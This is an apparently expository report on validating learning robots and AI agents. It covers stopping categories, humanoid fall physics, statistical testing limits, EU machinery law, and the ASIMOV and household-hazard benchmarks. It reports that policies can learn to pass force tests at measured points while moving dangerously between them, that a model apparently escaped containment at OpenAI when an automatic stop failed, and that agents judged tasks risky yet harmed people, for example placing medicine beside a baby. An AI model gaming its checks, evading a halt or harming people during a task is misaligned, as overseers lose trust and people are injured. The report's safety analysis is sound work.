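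A contactor only has to open once, but the walking controller has to keep working for as long as the robot stands, so a longer stop carries more risk. This matters most during maintenance, when most of the deaths in Layne's census happened. A technician might spend an hour beside a robot that stays upright only because its software is running. Sitting the robot down or hanging it from a frame before cutting the power would be much safer.

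The Siemens group tentatively compares its halt to a category 1 stop but leaves the classification open. Category 2 looks like the better match, since the motors stay on after the robot stops. If so, the halt does not qualify as an emergency stop, and the button must trigger a further step that leaves the power off and the robot supported.

### Why a sudden stop can cause a fall

A walking robot's body keeps moving forward when its feet stop. To come to rest, the robot has to put a foot far enough ahead. In the simplest model, the body is a single mass that stays at a constant height $h$ on a massless leg, and the foot has to land at the capture point

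$$x_c = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $x$ is the position of the centre of mass, $v$ is its forward speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the foot lands there, the body slows to a halt directly above it. If the foot lands short, the body passes over it and tips forward.

For a centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, the capture point is 13 cm ahead of it at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm ahead at 1 m/s. Suppose the stop command arrives when the robot is on one leg and the front edge of that foot is 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass. Even at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is beyond the foot, so the robot cannot stop without another step. A controller that freezes every joint at once prevents that step, so the robot falls. With both feet on the ground, one well in front of the other, the same robot might stop almost immediately.

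The stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride, and an integrator has to use the longest one. A humanoid also can't follow the usual advice to brake as hard as possible, because it may fall on the person it was stopping for. Thumm and Althoff's shield gained most of its efficiency from braking at the highest permitted acceleration, but it was controlling a robot arm.

Such a fall can do serious harm. A robot of about the G1's size, 35 kg and 1.3 m tall, releases roughly 200 joules if its centre of mass drops 0.6 m. In the force-limiting example, the chest absorbed 1.6 joules at the permitted limit. A person wouldn't absorb the full 200 joules, but even a small share would exceed that limit. The falling robot can also reach more than a metre from its feet, which a separation distance measured to the standing robot does not cover.

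Until someone can give the balancing function a safety rating, the Siemens group recommends limiting how often the system triggers a stop, keeping the walking speed low enough for the controller to recover, and physically protecting people from a falling robot. Limiting stops may be hard with a learning robot, because its route affects how often people break the light curtain, and in this cell the robot can also break it.

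### When the policy also keeps the robot upright

Updating a fixed arm's policy does not change its brakes, but if a humanoid's walking controller is learned, an update can change how long the robot takes to stop and whether it stays on its feet. A safety-rated controller outside the policy can still send the stop command at the right moment, but the policy has to carry it out, so the protection now depends on the policy.

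A separate stopping controller that never changes, like the one Long and colleagues used, restores some of the independence. But the task policy still determines the robot's posture, speed and load when that controller takes over. If a 35 kg robot holds a 3 kg part 40 cm in front of its body, their shared centre of mass moves forward about 3 cm, nearly a third of the 10 cm of foot in the example above. If an agent learns to carry two parts at once, a stop that had always worked in testing could fail. Rated limits on walking speed and payload would help for the same reason as on a fixed arm.

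Robots don't need legs for every task. A wheeled base with a wide, heavy bottom stays upright without power, so cutting the power is again a way to make the robot safe. This is a strong argument for using wheels on a learning robot that works on a flat factory floor.

### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard covers the safety of an industrial robot that has to balance. In proposing one, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industry.

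The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers legged and wheeled industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, the project page listed the standard as a committee draft on which consultation had begun. The draft still has to go through national comments and a vote before ISO can publish it. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the standard was still unpublished and had no announced date. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, describes a three-year schedule that started in July 2025, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

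The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before then. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) project entry, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), links the planned European version of the standard to that regulation. Until that version appears, manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety without a dedicated standard for balancing robots. Part 1 also covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integrating the robot into an application, which involves the load, the route and the people nearby.

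China is moving faster on some points. Its first six national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people (北京日报, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). That speed keeps the capture point close to the body but does not guarantee that a robot can stop mid-stride. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026).

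### Halting a software agent

Stopping a software agent can also leave a hazard behind, even though the agent has no body to balance. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. If an operator kills its process after it has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones, the data are lost. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall any e-mails it has sent, and other agents may go on following its instructions.

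Killing the process resembles a category 0 stop. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would be to complete or undo the current change first. Many databases can do this for changes within a single database by grouping them so that either all take effect or none do, but nobody can undo an e-mail that someone has read. Letting the agent do this work would also be unwise, since the operator may be stopping it because it can't be trusted. A separate program could do it instead, using a log that the agent cannot edit.

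In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system goes down, just as a spring closes a brake when the current fails.

OpenAI's 35 seconds is about 30 times the G1's worst-case response of 1.1 seconds, but the ratio doesn't measure relative danger because the robot's time includes detecting the person, while OpenAI's starts after a person or system has decided to intervene. Detection and reliability can matter far more than the speed of the halt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic stop at OpenAI failed in September 2026, and a run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

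An integrator can also convert a robot's stopping time into a distance, because people walk at a roughly known speed. Software has no such speed. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 70 in 35 seconds, and a thousand such agents take 70,000. Whether that matters depends on how many of those actions someone can reverse.

Knowing the longest time a halt can take is still useful, because engineers can plan for it. They could hold every payment and outgoing e-mail in a queue for ten minutes before releasing it. If a halt takes at most 35 seconds, that leaves a little over nine minutes to notice a problem and decide to stop, provided the halt also freezes the queue.

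## Validating behaviour that keeps changing

Integrators do most of their safety work before anyone works beside the robot. Validation means showing, by test and analysis, that the finished application meets its safety requirements in its intended use. The result holds only while the application stays the same, which is a fair assumption for a written program but not for a policy that is still learning.

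### Where the standards take behaviour as given

The integrator begins by writing down the tasks the robot will do, the people who will be near it, and the ways they might foreseeably misuse it, such as reaching past the arm to free a jammed part. The 2011 edition of Part 1 gave robot manufacturers its own list of points to consider. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition replaces this list with a single requirement to assess risk according to ISO 12100. Under either edition, someone has to know what the robot does before judging what might go wrong.

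In a force-limited application, the integrator then picks the points where the arm could hit or trap someone, puts a measuring device at each one and runs the program so that the arm hits the device. Measurements at a dozen well-chosen points are good evidence about a program with one path, but weak evidence about a policy that may later take a different one.

Once the measurements are acceptable, the integrator locks the safety settings. The 2025 edition describes how to confirm them with checksums, which cover settings such as speed limits and zones but not the task program. An integrator could easily compute another checksum over the policy's parameters. This would confirm that a robot with a frozen policy is running the tested network, but if the policy adapts online, the checksum would change at the first update and from then on show only that the test results belong to a different network.

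### Checking a program by hand

The new edition defines "program verification" and distinguishes manual, high-speed manual and automatic modes. To check a new program, a programmer typically runs it in manual mode, at no more than 250 mm/s, and releases the enabling switch if the arm moves toward something it shouldn't.

This works because a written path is nearly the same at any speed, whereas a policy's path may change with speed. The arm's speed is one of the network's inputs, so the network may command a motion at 250 mm/s that it would never command at 1 m/s. A slow run therefore provides little evidence about a fast one. Engineers could record a fast run and replay it slowly, but that would check only the recorded run.

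Exploration fits this mode even less well. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, allows a machine's dangerous functions to operate with a protective device switched off only in reduced-risk conditions and while somebody keeps a control pressed. A person could do that for the one to two and a half hours that most of the HIL-SERL tasks took to train, but nobody will do it for an agent that explores every night for a month.

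Unattended exploration therefore has to happen in automatic mode, with every safety function active, although that mode is meant for programs somebody has already checked. An easy, long-established solution is to let the agent explore behind a fence and have the integrator validate the result before the fence comes down. But the agent then can't learn from real co-workers, and that learning is often why a company wants a robot that learns on the job.

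### A frozen policy, a retrained one and one that never settles

A frozen policy is the easiest to validate, and probably the most common. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that most machine learning models in use have fixed parameters after release. The integrator can test the same network for as long as the budget allows, but cannot cover every case. Six joints with ten positions and ten speeds each give $10^{12}$ combinations. Adding ten values for each of the three coordinates of a worker's hand brings the total to $10^{15}$, which would take a simulator 32 years to check at a million combinations a second. Even this grid is coarse and leaves out the camera image.

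When engineers retrain a policy in batches, the integrator also needs a rule for what to test again. Testing everything is safe but slow. Retraining can shift behaviour anywhere, so it is unsound to test only what the engineers meant to change. A workable rule is to list every fact about the robot's behaviour that the safety argument relies on and check those facts for each version.

A policy that adapts online has no final version to test, but the integrator can still validate the range within which it adapts, if that range is small. Suppose the agent may adjust only its grip force, approach height and speed, each between fixed limits. These limits give eight combinations of extreme values, and if the hazards grow steadily towards the extremes, testing those eight covers everything in between. A network with a million adjustable parameters has no such small set of cases to test.

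Demand for adaptation will probably grow anyway. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 large robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety and real-time operation. A language model made most of the judgements, and the researchers compared it with experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Kube and colleagues count robust online adaptation among the abilities robots still need before they can take on new tasks with little engineering, but it is also the ability that most complicates validation.

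### Three million hours

Suppose an integrator wants to rely on the policy itself to avoid some dangerous event, and to show this by running the robot and waiting. If the event happens at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the integrator has to test for long enough that a policy with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through:

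$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

At $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, this comes to 3 million hours without a dangerous event. Running around the clock, one robot would need 342 years and a thousand robots would need 125 days. If one event occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. If the engineers then fix the cause, the count restarts at zero because the fix creates a new version.

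Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft designers often aim for a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate. They also ruled out a popular way to reduce the testing, which is to have several independently written programs vote. Each program would need far less testing if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do takes as much testing as before.

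In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only about a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. A long clean record justifies confidence in a further period of about the same length, but not in one a hundred times longer.

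A robot cell's safety target is a thousand times less strict than an airliner's, so testing a frozen policy in a large fleet is expensive but feasible. Updates make testing harder because they limit how long each version runs. The table shows the lowest rate of dangerous events that a fleet of 1,000 robots could demonstrate if each version ran without one until it was replaced.

| Time between updates | Hours on each version | Rate shown with 95% confidence (per hour) | Performance level with that rate |
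|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24,000 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | None |
| 7 days | 168,000 | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ | a |
| 30 days | 720,000 | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ | b |
| 125 days | 3,000,000 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | Borderline d |
| 1 year | 8,760,000 | $3.4\times10^{-7}$ | d |

The last column compares rates only, since a performance level also requires a suitable design. Even these figures make the updated policies look better supported than they are, because the evidence for each version is complete only on the day it goes out of use. Online adaptation makes the problem worse. If each of the 1,000 robots learns from its own work, the fleet soon runs 1,000 different policies. The robots' hours can then no longer be pooled as evidence for one policy, so gathering enough of them takes 342 years instead of 125 days.

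### How much old evidence is worth

Resetting the count to zero after every update may seem too strict. If a new version behaves exactly like the old one for 95% of its working time, the old hours should still count for that part. The engineers then need to show only that the other 5% adds fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous events per hour of work. That takes 150,000 hours in the changed situations, or about six days for the fleet, provided the engineers can identify and reproduce those situations.

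It is difficult to identify how a new version's behaviour differs from the old version's. Feeding last month's recorded inputs to both versions shows where their commands differ. But a different command early in a task takes the arm to places where the old version never went, and the recordings contain no inputs from those places. Small differences also add up along a path.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is optimistic to use the old version's record as a cautious estimate for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is better. Starting from the old program's record and adding new test results can produce more confidence than the evidence supports.

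Testers can also save time by skipping the uneventful hours. In 3 million hours of normal work, somebody might reach into the arm's path once every 100 hours, or 30,000 times in all. If those are the only moments when the policy could hurt anyone, a tester can stage one a minute with a dummy hand and finish in 500 hours. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did something similar for self-driving cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the simulated traffic to create dangerous moments, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

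This method is the best answer so far to the arithmetic, and a company that retrains a policy every month should use it. It depends on knowing which moments are dangerous, and on simulated people who behave like real ones. Engineers can learn the dangerous moments from experience when a robot's behaviour stays the same, but a learning agent may start doing something dangerous that nobody thought to simulate, such as throwing parts.

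### Why training finds the gaps in the tests

Dangerous behaviour in an optimised policy is not randomly distributed, but the estimates so far assume that it is, and so they give a test a fair chance of finding it. Suppose an integrator measures contact forces at twelve points, and the engineers retrain the policy until it passes. If training rewards speed everywhere but penalises force only at those points, the policy can learn to slow down there and move fast between them.

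Choosing among finished versions has the same effect. Suppose half of all versions contain a dangerous shortcut, and the tests catch 90% of those. Of the versions that pass, one in eleven is dangerous, so picking a passing version at random carries a risk of 9%. Now suppose the engineers collect twenty versions that pass and keep the fastest. If the dangerous shortcuts are what make a version fast, the risk is

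$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{20} \approx 85\%$$

The tests are as good as before, but the engineers have searched harder for a version that is fast and passes, and the dangerous versions that the tests missed fit those criteria best.

A test suite stays useful for longer if engineers keep its cases out of training and choose the measuring points after each update, for instance wherever the new version moves fastest near a fixture. But each time a version fails and the engineers retrain it in response, some information about the test gets into the policy. Because the suite loses value with use, a company that updates its robots every week needs a steady supply of new tests, or a safety argument that depends less on testing the policy.

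### Letting the monitor carry the claim

If a rated monitor alone keeps people safe, nobody has to validate the policy. The monitor has a specification, a known failure rate and a design that doesn't change when the policy does, so the evidence for its safety remains valid after every policy update. Integrators can also test the monitor without waiting for the policy to misbehave. They can write a program that deliberately drives the arm at a dummy at full speed, from every direction and with the heaviest load, and check whether the monitor stops it.

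For a fixed arm, this argument eliminates the 3 million hours for any hazard that the monitor fully controls. The integrator still has to check each fact that the monitor's limits depend on, one at a time.

| Fact the safety argument uses | If a device outside the policy enforces it | If somebody only observed it |
|---|---|---|
| The load is at most 2 kg | The gripper cannot lift more, so there is nothing to retest | Check what each new version picks up |
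| The arm stays 20 cm above the fixture | A monitored position limit holds, so there is nothing to retest | Measure the clearance again, and the clamping force if it has shrunk |
| No corner points towards the worker | The supplied parts have rounded edges | Examine the grasps of each new version |
| The monitor has to act only a few times a day | Usually no device does | Count the stops and compare them with the assumed number |

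The last row matters because an update to the policy can make the cell more dangerous even if the monitor works as well as before. Suppose the monitor fails to detect one approaching person in 100,000. If the policy relies on the monitor once every 100 hours, the cell has a dangerous event every 10 million hours on average. If an update makes the policy rely on it ten times an hour, the rate rises a thousandfold, to one every 10,000 hours. So even if the policy itself needs no validation, somebody needs to track how often it relies on the monitor and withdraw any update that makes it do so too often.

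### "Self-evolving behaviour" in EU law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the original date, 14 January, was one of several the EU had miscalculated. The regulation covers robots that a company builds for its own use as well as those it sells, but not machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. Many published experiments with learning robots would therefore fall outside it unless the same set-up were used on a production line.

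The European Union's regulation uses the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" for machines that learn, but does not define it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

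Together, these rules describe something close to a learning policy inside fixed external limits. A manufacturer can hardly foresee every path an agent might find, but it can foresee that the agent will try many different paths within a given space, up to a given speed and load. The manufacturer can assess that whole range of behaviour if a separate controller enforces the limits. Without such a controller, it would have to predict what the agent would learn.

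The regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification of its software or configuration. It must keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. These retention periods apply to safety software, so a policy outside the safety function may fall under only the general duty to record changes. It is unclear whether that duty covers each small parameter update. An adaptive robot that updates after every handover, at one handover a minute, would produce 480 versions in an eight-hour shift.

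### Who checks a learned safety function

Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and another is machines with such systems built in. The recitals give opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as the reasons.

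Learning inside the safety function triggers the outside assessment. A robot with a conventional speed monitor does not fall into either category just because its policy adapts all day. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise that only the embedded system needs this assessment, not the complete machine. For a person detector on a robot's wrist, the assessor would examine the detector but not necessarily the policy that decides where it points, even though an update to that policy can make the detector's test results out of date.

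It is also uncertain whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen person detector no longer learns, but nobody programmed its rules. Intertek, a certification company, interprets the regulation as applying based on what a system is capable of and not only on when it learns, so it could cover some frozen networks. This is one company's view, and certification companies earn money from assessments.

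The European Commission's guide might settle the point, but it will not be binding. The Commission released the first chapters in autumn 2026, including one on cybersecurity and parts of the control-system rules. In October, three months before manufacturers have to apply the law, the editors had still not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

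### When an update makes a new machine

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, and whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if it is made after the machine is on the market or in service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

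The agent learned to lift a 10 kg tray when the integrator had planned for 2 kg. If nobody foresaw this and the remedy is a load sensor connected to the safety controller, the change probably qualifies. If the integrator only lowers the speed limit in the existing controller, it probably doesn't, although the robot became just as dangerous in both cases. The change in the humanoid, which learned to carry two parts at once, could qualify under the condition on stability.

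The rule also assumes that somebody made the change. The recitals place the duty on "the person that carries out the substantial modification", but with online adaptation there may be no such person. The manufacturer designed the learning algorithm, the employer left it running, and the workers supplied the data. The most sensible reading is that a manufacturer who sells a robot that learns has planned for it to change. On that reading, the robot's ordinary learning is not a substantial modification, and the original risk assessment has to cover it.

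That reading spares companies a new assessment every week, but it also gives them a reason to describe changes as planned. The definition does not require the manufacturer to state which changes are planned, how anyone will test them or what result would block a release. A careful manufacturer will record all of this in the risk assessment, but the definition would also let a careless one write only that the robot improves with use.

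### The 2026 change to the AI Act

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, moving machinery to a list of products to which most of the act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the act's duties for high-risk AI. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and be presumed to conform.

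From January 2027 until these additions apply, possibly for more than 18 months, the regulation's existing text on self-evolving behaviour will have to provide most of the legal protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the wait for the new rules a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The objection is fair, but the move is not the main cause of the delay, since the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other products to the same day in August 2028. Those duties will start automatically, whereas the ones for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its text in time.

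The Commission does not have to carry Article 43 of the AI Act over into the machinery rules, an omission that matters particularly for learning robots. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Machinery may therefore keep its looser exemption for anything "foreseen or planned", unless the Commission chooses to add more provisions.

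### Change plans for medical software

US medical regulation has a more developed version of the planned change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is guidance for makers of medical devices that contain AI, who can submit a plan for future changes with their first application to sell a device. They can then make the changes the agency has authorised without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

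*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) describes a plan that covers the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For a robot that hands over parts, the modification might be monthly retraining of how it chooses its route, with the same gripper, parts and monitored zones. The method would specify the training data, the new measuring points and the results that block a release, such as a contact force above the limit or twice as many protective stops per hour. The impact assessment would list the facts in the safety argument that the new route could affect.

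This would work very well for a policy that engineers retrain in batches. It would also give the word "planned" some meaning, because the regulator reads the plan before the first sale. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require any outsider to read the plan if the learning takes place outside the safety function.

The plans are easier to use with medical software for two reasons. A program that looks for tumours in scans doesn't change the scans, so engineers can test every new version on the same images and compare the scores. A robot's policy changes where the arm goes and how people move around it, so engineers have to run each version, in a simulator or behind a fence, to get results they can compare. A doctor may also review a program's finding before anyone acts on it, while a robot arm acts within a fraction of a second.

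A plan removes the wait for permission, which might otherwise outlast the version itself if a company retrains every month. It doesn't reduce the number of test hours. For online adaptation, the method would have to run automatically, testing each update in a simulator and restoring the last good version whenever an update fails. The manufacturer would then have to validate this process, including its simulator, but the process, unlike the policy, could at least stay the same from month to month.

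## Harms that have no measured limit

To validate a robot, somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harmful. This is fairly easy for contact, because the harm is physical, instruments can measure it, and contact below a certain level does little damage. Many other harms lack at least one of these properties. A robot can stay within every force and distance limit and still hand someone a knife with the blade pointing at them, spill hot coffee on their lap, or pour bleach into a bucket that contains acid.

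Some of these harms have thresholds. Hot liquid burns skin only above a certain temperature, and a gas is toxic only above a certain concentration. But an arm's safety controller measures positions, speeds and forces, so it can't enforce a limit on the temperature of coffee unless the gripper has a thermometer. A sensor of this kind wouldn't help with a closed medicine bottle, which is dangerous next to a toddler but not on a high shelf, even if the arm makes the same movement to put it there.

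The robot standards deal with such hazards in the risk assessment, where the integrator examines a known tool, workpiece and task. If the workpiece is a knife, the integrator can require a sheath or have the robot put the knife on a tray instead of handing it over. This works well for one task, but not for a robot that takes instructions from anyone. Suppose a bench holds 50 objects and the robot accepts any request to put one object in or next to another. That makes 2,450 possible tasks, or 9,800 cases if each object can also be hot or cold. Most are harmless, but nobody is going to assess them all to find the harmful ones.

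### Robots that accept open instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) make such robots possible. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that can answer written questions about images. Engineers then train it on recorded demonstrations until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. As Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Jump In*, a VLA learns by imitating completed tasks, so that training doesn't teach it to decline one. Developers can also use a vision-language model as an agent that plans the task and calls a VLA, or simpler motion commands, to carry out each step.

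The survey by Kube and colleagues found that few of these models are close to ready for a factory. The researchers based their criteria on eleven groups of requirements from the literature on industrial use, and checking every model against them took 48,276 decisions. The highest-rated models did well in a few areas and poorly in the rest. Kube and colleagues conclude that further progress depends less on benchmark successes than on building safety, real-time operation and reliable perception into auditable systems. The language model that made most of the decisions was set up to be conservative, so it may have marked some models down for things their publications didn't mention.

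### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind sells access to models for controlling robots and has published more than most developers about these harms. It calls them failures of semantic safety, meaning they violate common-sense constraints on what a robot should do around people. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection. The model reasons about whether an action is safe before taking it, lower-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions, and the developers follow operating practices from the ISO standards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes, but together they stop most accidents.

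Layered safeguards protect less against harms that depend on what an object is and who can reach it. If three independent layers each miss 10% of hazards, only one hazard in a thousand gets through. But a collision-avoidance system won't stop an arm from setting a medicine bottle down within a baby's reach if the arm itself stays at a safe distance. Only the model's own judgement can prevent that, so if the model misses 10% of such hazards, a hundred in a thousand get through.

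The layers also overlap in the newest version. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks and directs a VLA. The same model is meant to refuse unsafe actions and stop the robot when someone comes too close, so both protections can fail at once if it mistakes a person for a coat on a chair.

Parada calls stopping for people "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". It is, but the standards require a rated safety function, and Google DeepMind says that an earlier version of the model has an ability to stop for people that is not one. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this restriction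 rules out most jobs in which a robot works beside people.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The first appeared in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which also tested written rules that a model consults before judging an action. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements 87.6% of the time when it followed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 94.7% of the time with the best rule set generated by Gemini.

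For the second version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used a US database that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from hospital emergency departments. One report describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Generative models turned such reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The questions cover what injury is likely, how severe it would be and whether a proposed action would help. For the videos, the model also has to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.

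Another 164 images test whether a model stays within the physical limits of a particular robot. For example, the instructions might state that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, and the model must point to the objects the robot may pick up. In September 2025, the leading models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but every model broke the robot's limits in at least 38.6% of the images.

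Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples made in the same way, and it broke the limits less often than any of the others. This shows the weakness was easy to reduce on images of that type, but it is weaker evidence about a real workshop because the training and test images came from the same process. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had already trained an earlier reasoning model on ASIMOV questions. As with contact measurements, a test is less informative about the hazards it leaves out once developers train on cases like those in the test.

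The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or someone comes too close, keeps the VLA from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asks a person when an instruction is ambiguous. The release posts gave no scores for it but charted results for two other safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists Google DeepMind's figures.

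| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

That is a large improvement in four months. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also reports a test in which the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. But 93.0% is far too low for a safety rating. If someone came within a metre of the robot once an hour and every error were a missed person, the function would fail dangerously 0.07 times an hour, which is 70,000 times the limit for PL d. Timing is also a problem. Utomo reports that the streaming version of the model accepts one camera frame per second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cross the one-metre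 zone between two frames.

A rated scanner can do that job instead. No rated device recognises a bad instruction, so the score for following safety instructions matters more. But that test covers only written constraints, and many dangerous requests break no written rule.

### Recognising a hazard and then causing it

Chang and colleagues built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out an otherwise harmless instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. The only safe response was to leave the task undone. They used 12 safe scenes with similar actions to check whether the robot could perform them at all. ISO 10218 doesn't cover homes, but the same problem arises with a factory robot that accepts open-ended instructions.

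The researchers ran twelve vision-language models as agents that controlled the arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place". A program checked the simulator for the dangerous situation after every step. Separately, the researchers showed each model the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table gives results for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Called it risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
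|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm only because it failed at nearly everything it tried. The capable models showed a large gap between judging risk and acting on that judgment. One remedy is to ask the model whether the task is risky before the arm moves, and block the task if the answer is yes. This might help a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous scenes. A model that classified every scene as risky would have scored 100%, but using it for this check would block every task.

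In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the agent did not mention the victim or the danger in its written thoughts. Telling the agents to reason before acting made almost no difference, but reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

Poisoning was the worst category. The agents put medicine or cleaning products next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, in 61.1% of these episodes and refused in only 6.7%. In one case, Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine beside a baby while taking care to stay clear of the baby. Separation monitoring would not have stopped the robot, because it kept its distance.

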